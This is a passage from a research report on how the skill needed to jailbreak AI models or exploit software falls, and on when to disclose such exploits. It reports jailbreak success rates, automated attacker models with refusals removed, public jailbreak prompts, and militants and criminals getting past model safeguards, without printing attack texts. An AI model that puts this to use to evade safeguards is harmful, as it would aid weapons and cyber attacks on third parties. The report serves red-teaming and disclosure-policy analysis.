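Another approach is to measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people attack AI models, uses attacks from those contests to test new releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these rates for models it reported on in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
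| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an attack takes much skill, since a simple program can retry it. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because some attacks work nearly every time on a given model and others never do. One success is also much less than a universal jailbreak, so these percentages can't be compared with FAR.AI's.

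The rates describe an attacker with access to a collection of other people's attacks. Gray Swan's figures for human contestants better show how skill varies. The 4,508 contestants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, but only 1,179 contestants (26%) ever got a model to break its rules. Overall, 2.8% of messages succeeded, so if everyone had been equally skilled, a person who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one success.

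So many people probably never succeeded because many gave up after a few messages, because a minority are far better at jailbreaking than everyone else, or both. Those who succeeded at least once did so 133 times each on average. The number of messages each person sent would show whether most people mainly lack skill or persistence.

Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Cisco tested 15 closed models in May 2026 with single messages and with longer conversations. The success rate rose from about 2% with single messages to 11% with conversations against Claude Opus 4.5, and from about 3% to 25% against GPT-5.4. It fell for three Amazon models. Single-message tests alone would make GPT-5.4 look almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5, but longer conversations succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

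The number of attempts was a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort when a person had to write each one. Now that a model can write them, the number depends more on the attacker's budget than on their patience. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in which software generated hundreds of thousands of attempts, covering 7,826 harmful requests.

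### When the attacker is a model

If a model can find jailbreaks by itself, the skill a person needs to find one may depend on which models they can use. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacker model with a target model. They removed the refusals from 22 open models so that these would carry out attacks, and used 29 models as targets, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used automated methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

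More capable models were better attackers, and their average success across the targets rose almost linearly with their score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. More capable targets were generally harder to break, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

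Panfilov and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve, which they fit separately for each target:

> logit(success rate) = a + b × capability gap, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's. The number *a* reflects how well protected the target is against an equally capable attacker, and *b* reflects how strongly the gap affects the success rate. With invented values of 0 for *a* and 2 for *b*, an attacker that scores 0.62 succeeds on about 8% of requests against a target that scores 0.85. If someone releases an open model that also scores 0.85, using that model as the attacker raises the success rate to 50%.

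The skill floor of a model already in use can therefore fall when a better attacker model becomes available, even if nobody publishes a jailbreak and the target model does not change. The person directing the attack needs only to run the software and obtain a capable model that will not refuse the task. A novice may then discover jailbreaks that previously took a specialist, but may still lack the subject skill to use the results.

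Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as targets improve, because people's abilities stay roughly the same. If so, human testers will report more expert hours even while attackers who use models find the work no harder. A developer that relied on human testers alone would overestimate the skill floor. Testers can avoid this by also using the best attacking models.

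The UK AI Security Institute found a much weaker link between a model's capability and its robustness. In a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, the target model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to human attackers. The institute concluded that the effort a developer puts into safeguards matters more.

The two results are compatible. Panfilov and colleagues compared models ranging from very small ones to the best of early 2025, and gave all the targets the same safety instructions. Capability is bound to matter over such a wide range. Among leading models, capability varies less and safeguards vary a lot. Even in their study, four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their capability predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Classifiers and monitoring could also keep the minimum skill needed to jailbreak a model high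 after stronger attackers appear, but a newer model won't necessarily be safer just because it is more capable.

### Why testing gives only an upper bound

If a tester with a certain level of skill succeeds, the skill floor can't be higher than that level, but it can be much lower, because there may be an easier method that nobody has found. For example, timing professional locksmiths would have made the Kryptonite bicycle lock seem far harder to open than it was, since a cyclist could open it with a ballpoint pen.

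A failed test is even weaker evidence, since it shows only that certain people failed with certain methods. Timm and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol exists, finding it would cost an attacker at least $14,200. This lower bound applies only to an attacker who searches at random through the same kinds of combinations. It also depends on the size of the test. By their formula, if they had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the minimum cost would have roughly doubled, even though the models would be no safer.

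The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues consider these attacks more powerful but say they also need more resources. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Claude Fable 5 came out four months later, so the announcement is not direct evidence about that model, but it shows that the best-defended systems can have weaknesses that a test like FAR.AI's would miss.

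A model with no known universal jailbreak can still have narrower ones. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government knew of it by the third day after the model's release.

Testers can roughly estimate how many jailbreaks they have missed by having two teams search independently and comparing their lists, a method biologists also use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks, so it has probably found about half of all those that exist, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 different jailbreaks in total, so about five remain. If the lists hardly overlapped, the estimate would be far higher.

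The estimate will usually be too low for jailbreaks, because teams with similar training tend to think of the same things. It would be more reliable if one team came from outside the field, since its members might try something that no specialist would consider.

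## How fast easy exploits spread

The skill needed to use an exploit can fall quickly after someone discovers it. Someone writes the method down, other people copy it, and a programmer may turn it into a tool that takes almost no skill to use. With ordinary software, this can take anywhere from hours to years. Researchers have long records of attacks on ordinary software but much less evidence on jailbreaks.

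### From expert to tool

*Attributing Hacks* (2016), a paper on attacks against websites, describes how an exploit typically spreads. A highly skilled hacker finds it and keeps it private while there are plenty of vulnerable sites to attack. When those run low, the hacker sells the exploit or publishes it to gain a reputation. Toolmakers then add it to popular kits, and "script kiddies", people who run attack tools without understanding them, use the kits on sites that are still vulnerable. By then there are fewer targets but many more attackers, so a second wave of break-ins often follows.

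Publishing an exploit removes the need for discovery skill. A kit removes most of the need for reproduction skill, and it can also reduce the need for subject skill if it handles what comes after the break-in, such as installing ransomware. A jailbreak that is a short text can be copied without a kit, so a single forum post can remove the need for both discovery and reproduction skill.

Beginners don't get every exploit that experts find. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) describes a criminal market where new exploits tend to appear first as separate products. Exploit kits introduced many exploits when they entered the market in 2011 but fewer later, apparently because their makers select only the most reliable ones.

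Attackers can also get access from a group that has already broken in, instead of using an exploit themselves. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In 30% of the ransomware cases from 2025, the attackers got in through an earlier break-in, twice the share in 2024. The first group often installs the second group's software during the initial attack, and the median time before the first group hands over access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

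People can find an exploit independently, but this usually spreads it much more slowly than copying does. If 1,000 people are looking for a certain jailbreak and each has a 0.1% chance of finding it in a given month, an average of one person a month will find it. A forum post with 10,000 readers gives it to all of them at once. Independent discovery also adds only people skilled enough to find the exploit, while most readers of a forum post may have no such skill.

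People can sometimes tell copying from independent discovery, because copies share wording or code and independent finders usually write their own. Timing is a weaker clue. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2025 at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before there was a patch, and three more did so after the patches came out in late July. The three later groups probably learned from the disclosure. The first two may have found the flaws separately, or one may have got them from the other. The frequency of rediscovery matters mainly for deciding when to publish, which is a separate question.

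### What public exploit code does to attacks

Attacks can spread very quickly when a flaw is common and easy to exploit. After someone posted details of the Log4Shell flaw on GitHub, a security firm saw a large increase in mass scanning within two hours, according to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025). Within five days of the flaw becoming public, the network company Cloudflare was detecting about 400 exploit attempts per second. In December 2025, attackers targeted more than 50 organisations within hours of the release of demonstration code for React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web development framework. *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, an opinion column in SC Media, gives that figure. Its author favours publication and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

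Cases like these are well known because they were extreme. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* covers more ordinary flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It uses data from 13 million devices and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, along with separate records of attacks. Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with published exploit code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as the others. When the code came out before the patch, attacks started 98 days earlier on average.

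Some of that difference would exist without the code, because researchers like to write exploits for widely used software, which attackers also prefer to target. Comparing the same flaws before and after disclosure avoids this problem. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises an older study of this kind by Bilge and Dumitraş, who used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. This is the best direct evidence that the skill needed to exploit a flaw can drop sharply once the flaw is public, although the 100,000-fold increase is the most extreme case and 18 flaws is a small sample.

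However, public exploit code is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports from the same Cyentia research that public code existed for only 6.5% of flaws, and most of those showed no sign of exploitation. About two-thirds of the exploitations observed in companies had no known public code. Some attacks don't need any, and skilled groups write their own. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks first came to light because attackers were already exploiting them. About a third of the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

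Much of the published exploit code is also poor. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws from 2025, and attributes much of the growth since the previous year to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work or is misleading. An expert can quickly discard a broken exploit, but a beginner may not be able to tell it from a working one, so more public exploits don't necessarily reduce the skill an attacker needs.

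### How soon attacks begin

Published figures for the time between disclosure and exploitation differ by many months. Kutscher gives an average for the cases Google tracks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers all 495 flaws VulnCheck added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy combine several public catalogues and other records of attacks.

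| Source | What it measures | Latest figure | Earlier figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kutscher | Mean time from patch to first exploitation | −7 days (2025, estimated) | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to earliest evidence of exploitation | 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 days (2025) |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Median time from disclosure to earliest evidence of exploitation, if the evidence came later | 298 days (records to November 2026) | None |

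A few long-running secret attacks can by themselves make the average time from patch to exploitation negative. Kutscher takes the negative average to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists, but the average alone doesn't establish this. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 1, 2, 10 and 12 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days, although four of the five attacks came after the patch and the median is 2 days after it.

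In Garrity's figures, 29% of exploited flaws were under attack by the day of publication in 2025, and 23% in the first half of 2026. The median delay still fell by a third, so the speed-up must have come from flaws that attackers started using after publication. Faster copying could explain this, but so could security companies detecting attacks sooner.

The number of flaws exploited soon after publication has not clearly increased. Garrity counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable periods of the two previous years. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted only newly disclosed flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more, and found that the number with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The two companies use different evidence and select flaws differently, so a change in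 either count may reflect what that company can see more than what attackers are doing.

The exploitation dates are a bigger problem. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had dates for 3,756 flaws, but 2,401 of these were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. They calculated the 298-day median without 1,041 dates that fell on days when somebody had added a whole backlog of entries, but most of the remaining dates are still listing dates, and the attacks began earlier. In an earlier version of their data, 40% of the exploitation dates were the dates on which somebody had published an exploit, which would have made it impossible to tell whether attacks follow publication.

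Even with perfect dates, these figures would describe only the first known attacker. If one intelligence agency exploits a flaw for a year before disclosure and thousands of criminals exploit it afterwards, the flaw counts as a single large negative number. Knowing when the hundredth or thousandth attacker began exploiting a flaw would be more useful for estimating the harm that results when exploits require less skill.

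Most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck recorded 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 published in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7 in the second half of 2023. The ratio fell because companies and researchers are publishing many more flaws. Garrity points out that attacks often come months or years after a flaw is published, so it's too early to know how many of the newest flaws attackers will use.

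### The work-averse attacker

Attackers may ignore most flaws because they don't need them. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) assume that developing a new exploit is expensive but reusing an old one costs almost nothing. Attackers who want to break into as many computers as possible therefore keep using the old one until it stops bringing in enough money.

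In their model, the number of computers that an exploit still works on shrinks steadily as owners install patches:

> Vulnerable computers at time t = N × θ × e^(−λt)

N is the number of computers, θ is the share that initially had the flaw, and λ is the speed of patching. Suppose a million computers have the flaw, and every six months their owners patch 90% of those still vulnerable. The exploit still works on 100,000 computers after six months and 10,000 after a year. A second exploit for the same version of the software would mostly reach the same computers, so an attacker has little reason to pay for it. An exploit for a different program might reach many new computers, which would justify the cost sooner.

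The model's three main predictions are that such attackers will use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits. Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions with Symantec's records, up to 2013, of attacks on more than a million computers. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers to see whether the second used the same flaw as the first. The second attack became more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of the second attacks used the same flaw.

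They found one exception to the rule of one exploit per version. Attackers exploited two flaws in Internet Explorer 7 that researchers had disclosed 98 days apart. This fits the model because the second exploit took almost no work to make. The public exploit code for one flaw was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with different variable names.

The regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked, and Symantec's records don't identify the attackers. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation could instead be that only a few people can write good exploits and those people are busy. They consider this unlikely because many sellers compete on criminal markets. The model also doesn't cover spies and other attackers who choose specific victims and prepare an attack for each.

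Under either explanation, AI that writes exploits cheaply should make attackers switch sooner, because it either removes the cost that makes them wait or adds to the supply of people who can do the work. In the model, an attacker whose development cost falls to zero may add a new exploit at any time. The slow pace in data from 2013 is therefore weak evidence about attackers with AI agents.

Software exploits lose their usefulness gradually as owners install patches over months, but a developer that blocks a jailbreak on its own servers stops it from working for every user on the same day. A work-averse attacker then has to find another jailbreak or move to a model that doesn't need one. With an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, the developer can't change the copies people already have. A jailbreak keeps working on those copies for as long as anybody uses them,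 so the minimum skill it requires can fall but can't rise again.

### Jailbreaks in circulation

*"Do Anything Now"* (2024), by Shen, Chen and colleagues, is the main historical study of public jailbreaks. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in open datasets, then compared the texts to sort them into 131 groups of related versions. Over the year, people increasingly shared jailbreaks on websites that collect prompts instead of in discussion forums, so a newcomer could pick one from a list without following the conversation. A small core of enthusiasts seem to have done most of the refinement, as the users of 28 accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

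Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. This suggests that publicity alone didn't get a jailbreak blocked in 2023. However, a prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working, and the study can't show how many people used them. The count of prompts also overstates the number of independent discoveries, since most were variations on fewer ideas.

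Developers have since become better at blocking known jailbreak texts, which is why FAR.AI had to rewrite the public techniques for its 2026 tests. People still publish new ones, and according to Gleave, many jailbreakers post their findings on X because the official reporting programmes would require them to keep those findings secret. The skill needed to use a published jailbreak may therefore fall to almost nothing for a few days or weeks, then rise again after the developer blocks it. Beginners lose access first, because anyone who can reword the text can keep using it for longer.

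Many supposed jailbreaks also gave users little help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) showed that earlier tests had counted vague or useless answers as successes, and that techniques which overcame a model's refusals often made its answers worse. A beginner may not notice when an answer is wrong. Poor answers are less of a problem with jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact, which are the ones most worth copying.

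### Use by criminals and armed groups

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said that both main factions used commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosive devices. The factions used jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts to get past safeguards, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

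The know-how mostly spread through training. Over several years, the Islamic State gave its West African faction encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on prompting and bypassing restrictions, according to ASIS International. Factions set up teams of five to 20 people to query the models for everyone else, so most fighters needed no prompting skill. This is another reason to count groups instead of individuals.

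Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, writes that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". It is unclear how many attempts failed, or how much of the useful advice came from ordinary answers that no safeguard would have blocked. The accounts also depend on the memories of former members of the group. The interviews are still much better evidence than a forum post, because they show people with a violent purpose making organised use of the methods.

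The Decoder describes how one faction used AI to learn a motorcycle jump from a film, so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training, and eight made the jump. Juelich notes that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

For ordinary crime, the best evidence about unskilled offenders comes from AI developers' threat reports. In August 2025, Anthropic described a seller who used Claude to build ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller depended on the model for core parts of the program, such as the encryption. AI supplied technical skill to one person, who then packaged the result for buyers who might have even less. But developers must infer a user's skill from conversations, and an expert who leaves routine work to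 a model can look much like a beginner. Developers also see only the offenders they catch, who may be less careful than the rest.

### AI agents and ordinary hacking

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) focuses on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI agent carry out an attack. Many were originally made for professional security testers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine them with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

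According to the NCSC, these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. It also says that attackers are using them only against familiar weaknesses, and that they give a typical attacker nothing that wasn't already available. In the expected-harm formula, they most clearly change the number of attempts each attacker can make. A framework that can plan and correct its own work presumably also helps people who couldn't do so themselves, but the NCSC doesn't say how many of the new attacks come from beginners. The FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so skilled attackers want an easy tool too.

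Cheap open models also reduce the need for jailbreaks. As long as forgotten passwords and unpatched servers are common, a weaker model that already complies with requests may be good enough for an attacker. Jailbreaking a leading model helps most when the target is well defended or the task is too hard for open models.

The frameworks are noisy for now, so they are easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future ones could be built for stealth. It says good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The new attackers, or the extra attempts by existing ones, are therefore most dangerous to organisations that neglect basic security.

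Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerned newly discovered flaws and the later one concerned old weaknesses that AI agents find and exploit more quickly.

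Other evidence also suggests that AI-discovered flaws have not led to a wave of attacks. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the share for all flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the large US companies that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, through Project Glasswing. These companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology companies that had no access. The share of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, while the number exploited didn't change.

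Mosk's result is good news for defenders but weak evidence about easy exploits. The companies found the flaws first and could fix them before telling anyone, so attackers who learned of a flaw from its disclosure were usually late. An attacker who uses a similar model to search somebody else's system doesn't disclose the flaws they find. Garrity's figures also stop at the end of June, before the rise that the NCSC describes. Mandiant did not attribute the breaches of 2025 to AI, but that judgement predates most of the tools now in use.

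### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how fast software exploits or jailbreaks spread among people of different skill levels. Such a study would have to count how many people used an exploit on each day after its publication and estimate how skilled they were. Security companies count attacked computers, which doesn't reveal how many people carried out the attacks. Researchers who collect jailbreaks from forums can count the posts, but not the readers who tried the jailbreaks.

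Developers of hosted models can measure this spread more easily, because they could search their logs for a published jailbreak and count the accounts that sent it each day. An account's earlier questions would give a rough idea of its owner's skill. Suppose that 500 accounts used a jailbreak in its first week and 400 of them had never asked a technical question about hacking. That would show that the jailbreak reached beginners almost at once, but not whether any of them could do damage with the answers. If most of the 500 accounts belonged to experienced security researchers, the developer could reasonably wait for better evidence before deciding on the severity rating.

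Counts like these could be too low or too high and would need correcting. People who rewrite the text would be harder to find, and they are likely to be more skilled than those who paste it unchanged. People who use several accounts, as the former Boko Haram members described, would be counted more than once.

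## When to disclose an easy exploit

Someone who finds an exploit that beginners could use has to decide whom to tell and when. People who find software flaws have argued about this for decades and mostly settled on coordinated disclosure, in which they first report the flaw privately and then publish it after an embargo. AI developers have adopted parts of that system, but jailbreaks differ from software flaws in ways that affect who benefits from a warning.

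### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder can report a flaw directly to the product's maker or through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC forwards the report to the affected makers and negotiates the disclosure date with them. It may also tell outside experts, makers whose products turn out to be unaffected, and critical infrastructure operators it thinks are at risk.

Embargoes usually have a deadline, so that a maker can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses a flaw to the public after 45 days even if there is no patch. CERT/CC considers this deadline tight for a large organisation. But in its experience, finders who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often publish it themselves to force the maker to act.

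| Finder or coordinator | Usual deadline | Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely shorter, with no fixed number |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days |

Project Zero is a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives a maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. For example, if the patch arrives on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team normally publishes then, though it may allow up to 14 more days for a patch that is nearly ready. Google Project Zero (2019) reports only 10 extensions in 2,103 cases and credits its deadlines with making one maker respond 40% faster.

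The deadline is seven days because secrecy is less useful once attackers have the exploit. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes the aim as taking away the attackers' advantage and making defenders aware. However, the only attacker may be a spy agency that uses the exploit sparingly. If the exploit is also easy to copy, publishing it after a week without a patch gives it to thousands of criminals as well. Neither policy makes an exception for that case.

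### Two arguments about easy exploits

In spring 2026, members of oss-security, a mailing list about the security of open-source software, argued about flaws found with AI tools. A message archived by Openwall (2026) summarised one position: if a publicly available model can find a flaw, maintainers should assume that the flaw is already public. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) quotes another participant, who called public reports absurd because they "add timeline pressure and enable attackers".

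The case for publishing early is stronger when almost anyone can find the exploit, because attackers will soon have it anyway and an embargo mainly hides it from users who could have protected themselves. But if the exploit is easy to reproduce from the published description, almost any reader can attack on the day of publication, when a fix may be weeks away, and that is a reason to wait.

Many exploits are both easy to find and easy to use, so the two arguments often apply to the same flaw. It is more useful to ask how many of the people who could use a published recipe could have found the exploit on their own.

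Suppose a fix will take 90 days. If the finder keeps quiet, each person able to find the exploit unaided has it for half that time on average. If the finder publishes at once, everyone able to follow the recipe has it for the whole time, but the warning lets owners protect 70% of the vulnerable systems, for instance by switching off a feature. The last two columns show the average number of people who have the exploit multiplied by the share of systems still open to it. All the numbers are invented.

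| Exploit | People who could find and use it unaided | People who could use a published recipe | Exposure if secret | Exposure if published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to find, easy to use | 800 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Hard to find, easy to use | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 300 |
| Easy to find, hard to use | 15 | 20 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Hard to find, hard to use | 10 | 20 | 5 | 6 |

Under these assumptions, immediate publication is better if more than 60% of the people who could use the recipe could have found it themselves. Publishing an exploit that is hard to find but easy to use would be the worst mistake, because it multiplies exposure by 60. In the other three rows, the wrong choice raises exposure by at most a third. So a finder who can't tell how hard the exploit was to discover has good reason to wait.

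Publication may also push the maker to fix the flaw sooner. If it cut the time to a fix from 90 days to 45, total exposure after publication would be halved. That would favour publishing the exploit that is hard both to find and to use, but not the one that is hard to find and easy to use. If owners can do nothing to protect themselves, the warning has no direct value, and publication can help only by pushing the maker to act.

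### Publishing a warning without the recipe

A finder can also warn people that a flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. Google's Project Zero began a trial of this in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). Its public list of these reports, *Reporting Transparency*, was still growing in November 2026.

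The Linux kernel project has different rules for flaws found with AI. Anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", because the security team has seen several researchers report the same bug at about the same time, often on the same day. But the finder must not publish a *reproducer*, a program or set of steps that triggers the bug, and should only mention that one is available. The use of AI serves as a rough sign that the bug takes little skill to find, and keeping the reproducer private makes it harder for beginners to exploit.

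The protection is weaker if an AI model can write the missing part. Bagnall (2026), who works on the free file-sharing program Samba, noted in the same mailing-list discussion that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, and concluded that it matters more for everyone to patch at the same time, "to the extent we worry about opportunistic low-skill attacks". Project Zero's extra 30 days have the same weakness, since an attacker can study the patch as soon as it comes out. VulnCheck treats any published patch as public disclosure.

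### How often others find the same flaw

Estimates of how often somebody else independently finds the same flaw (rediscovery) differ by more than a factor of ten. One of the lowest comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examines 207 exploits that a private research group held between 2002 and 2016. The group serves as a stand-in for a government's hackers. In a typical 90-day period, outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws the group was keeping secret. The figure was 5.7% for a year and 40% for all 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

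A 90-day embargo would carry almost no risk of rediscovery if those numbers applied to every flaw, but RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public. If a rival spy agency found the same flaw and kept it secret, RAND still counted the flaw as not rediscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also describes the dataset as small and potentially idiosyncratic.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that at least two parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so at least 13% of the Android flaws were reported again within a month. Herr and colleagues suggest that software makers should patch flaws faster if others tend to rediscover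 them quickly.

Duplicates can be hard to count. Herr and colleagues had to lower their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox after finding that some duplicates came from Google's automated testing software or from one person reporting twice.

Differences in skill at finding flaws probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. BUSBY was a specialist group looking for flaws it could use for years, while many of the reports that Herr and colleagues counted came from outsiders seeking rewards for flaws in the same few products. If so, RAND's figures are a better guide to flaws that only experts can find, and Herr and colleagues' figures to ordinary ones. Neither study measured skill, and both predate AI tools that can search for flaws.

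Those tools seem to have made rediscovery much more common. In April 2026, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, replied that the kernel team was getting duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). In May, Bagnall estimated that "maybe a third" of valid Samba security bugs had more than one report. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, Torvalds, the founder of Linux, blamed people running the same tools on the same code and called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable".

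These are maintainers' impressions rather than measured rates, but maintainers at three separate projects or companies agree. Their impressions are also of people who report flaws, and attackers may behave differently. Garrity's figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that they did, since attackers exploited AI-discovered flaws no more often than others. So criminals may not yet have looked for a flaw, even if it is easy enough to find that three researchers report it in a week. Relying on them not to look for 90 days would still be unwise, because they can use the same tools.

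### What publication does to attacks

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on flaws whose finders told everyone immediately ("full disclosure") with attacks on flaws whose finders first told only the maker or security companies ("limited disclosure"). It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Under full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

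In their summary for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that full disclosure also makes defenders act faster, so attackers give up on the flaw earlier. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. But the same number of attacks can do more harm if more of them happen before a patch. Ransbotham and Mitra also note that weaker or less sophisticated parts of society may suffer more from disclosure decisions. A small clinic, for example, may not see a warning for weeks, while a bank can respond the same evening.

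Full disclosure sped up attacks more at times when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders. 2026 has been such a time. According to Carrier Management (2026), Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and Google fixed 433 in one Chrome update, up from 11 in the equivalent 2025 update. If the pattern still holds, publishing before a fix is riskier now than when the study came out.

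The study is the best available evidence on the effect of disclosure policy, but it can't settle the question for easy exploits. Finders chose how to disclose each flaw, and those who published immediately may have found different kinds of flaw. The published results also don't separate exploits that beginners could copy from those that needed an expert, and that distinction is where the predictions of the two arguments differ.

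### Why jailbreaks are different

The owner of a vulnerable computer can install a patch, switch off a feature or disconnect the machine. When somebody uses a jailbreak to plan an attack on a third party, neither the future victim nor the model's ordinary users can change the model, so in the calculation above a public warning would protect nobody directly. Only the developer, other developers and sometimes a government can act, and a finder can tell all of them privately. The case for early publication is therefore weaker for most jailbreaks than for software flaws, even if the jailbreak is easy to find.

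Publishing an easy exploit is sometimes justified. A company that has let an AI agent control its systems can limit the agent's access if it learns that outsiders can hijack the agent. Publication can also push a developer to act when it has ignored private reports.

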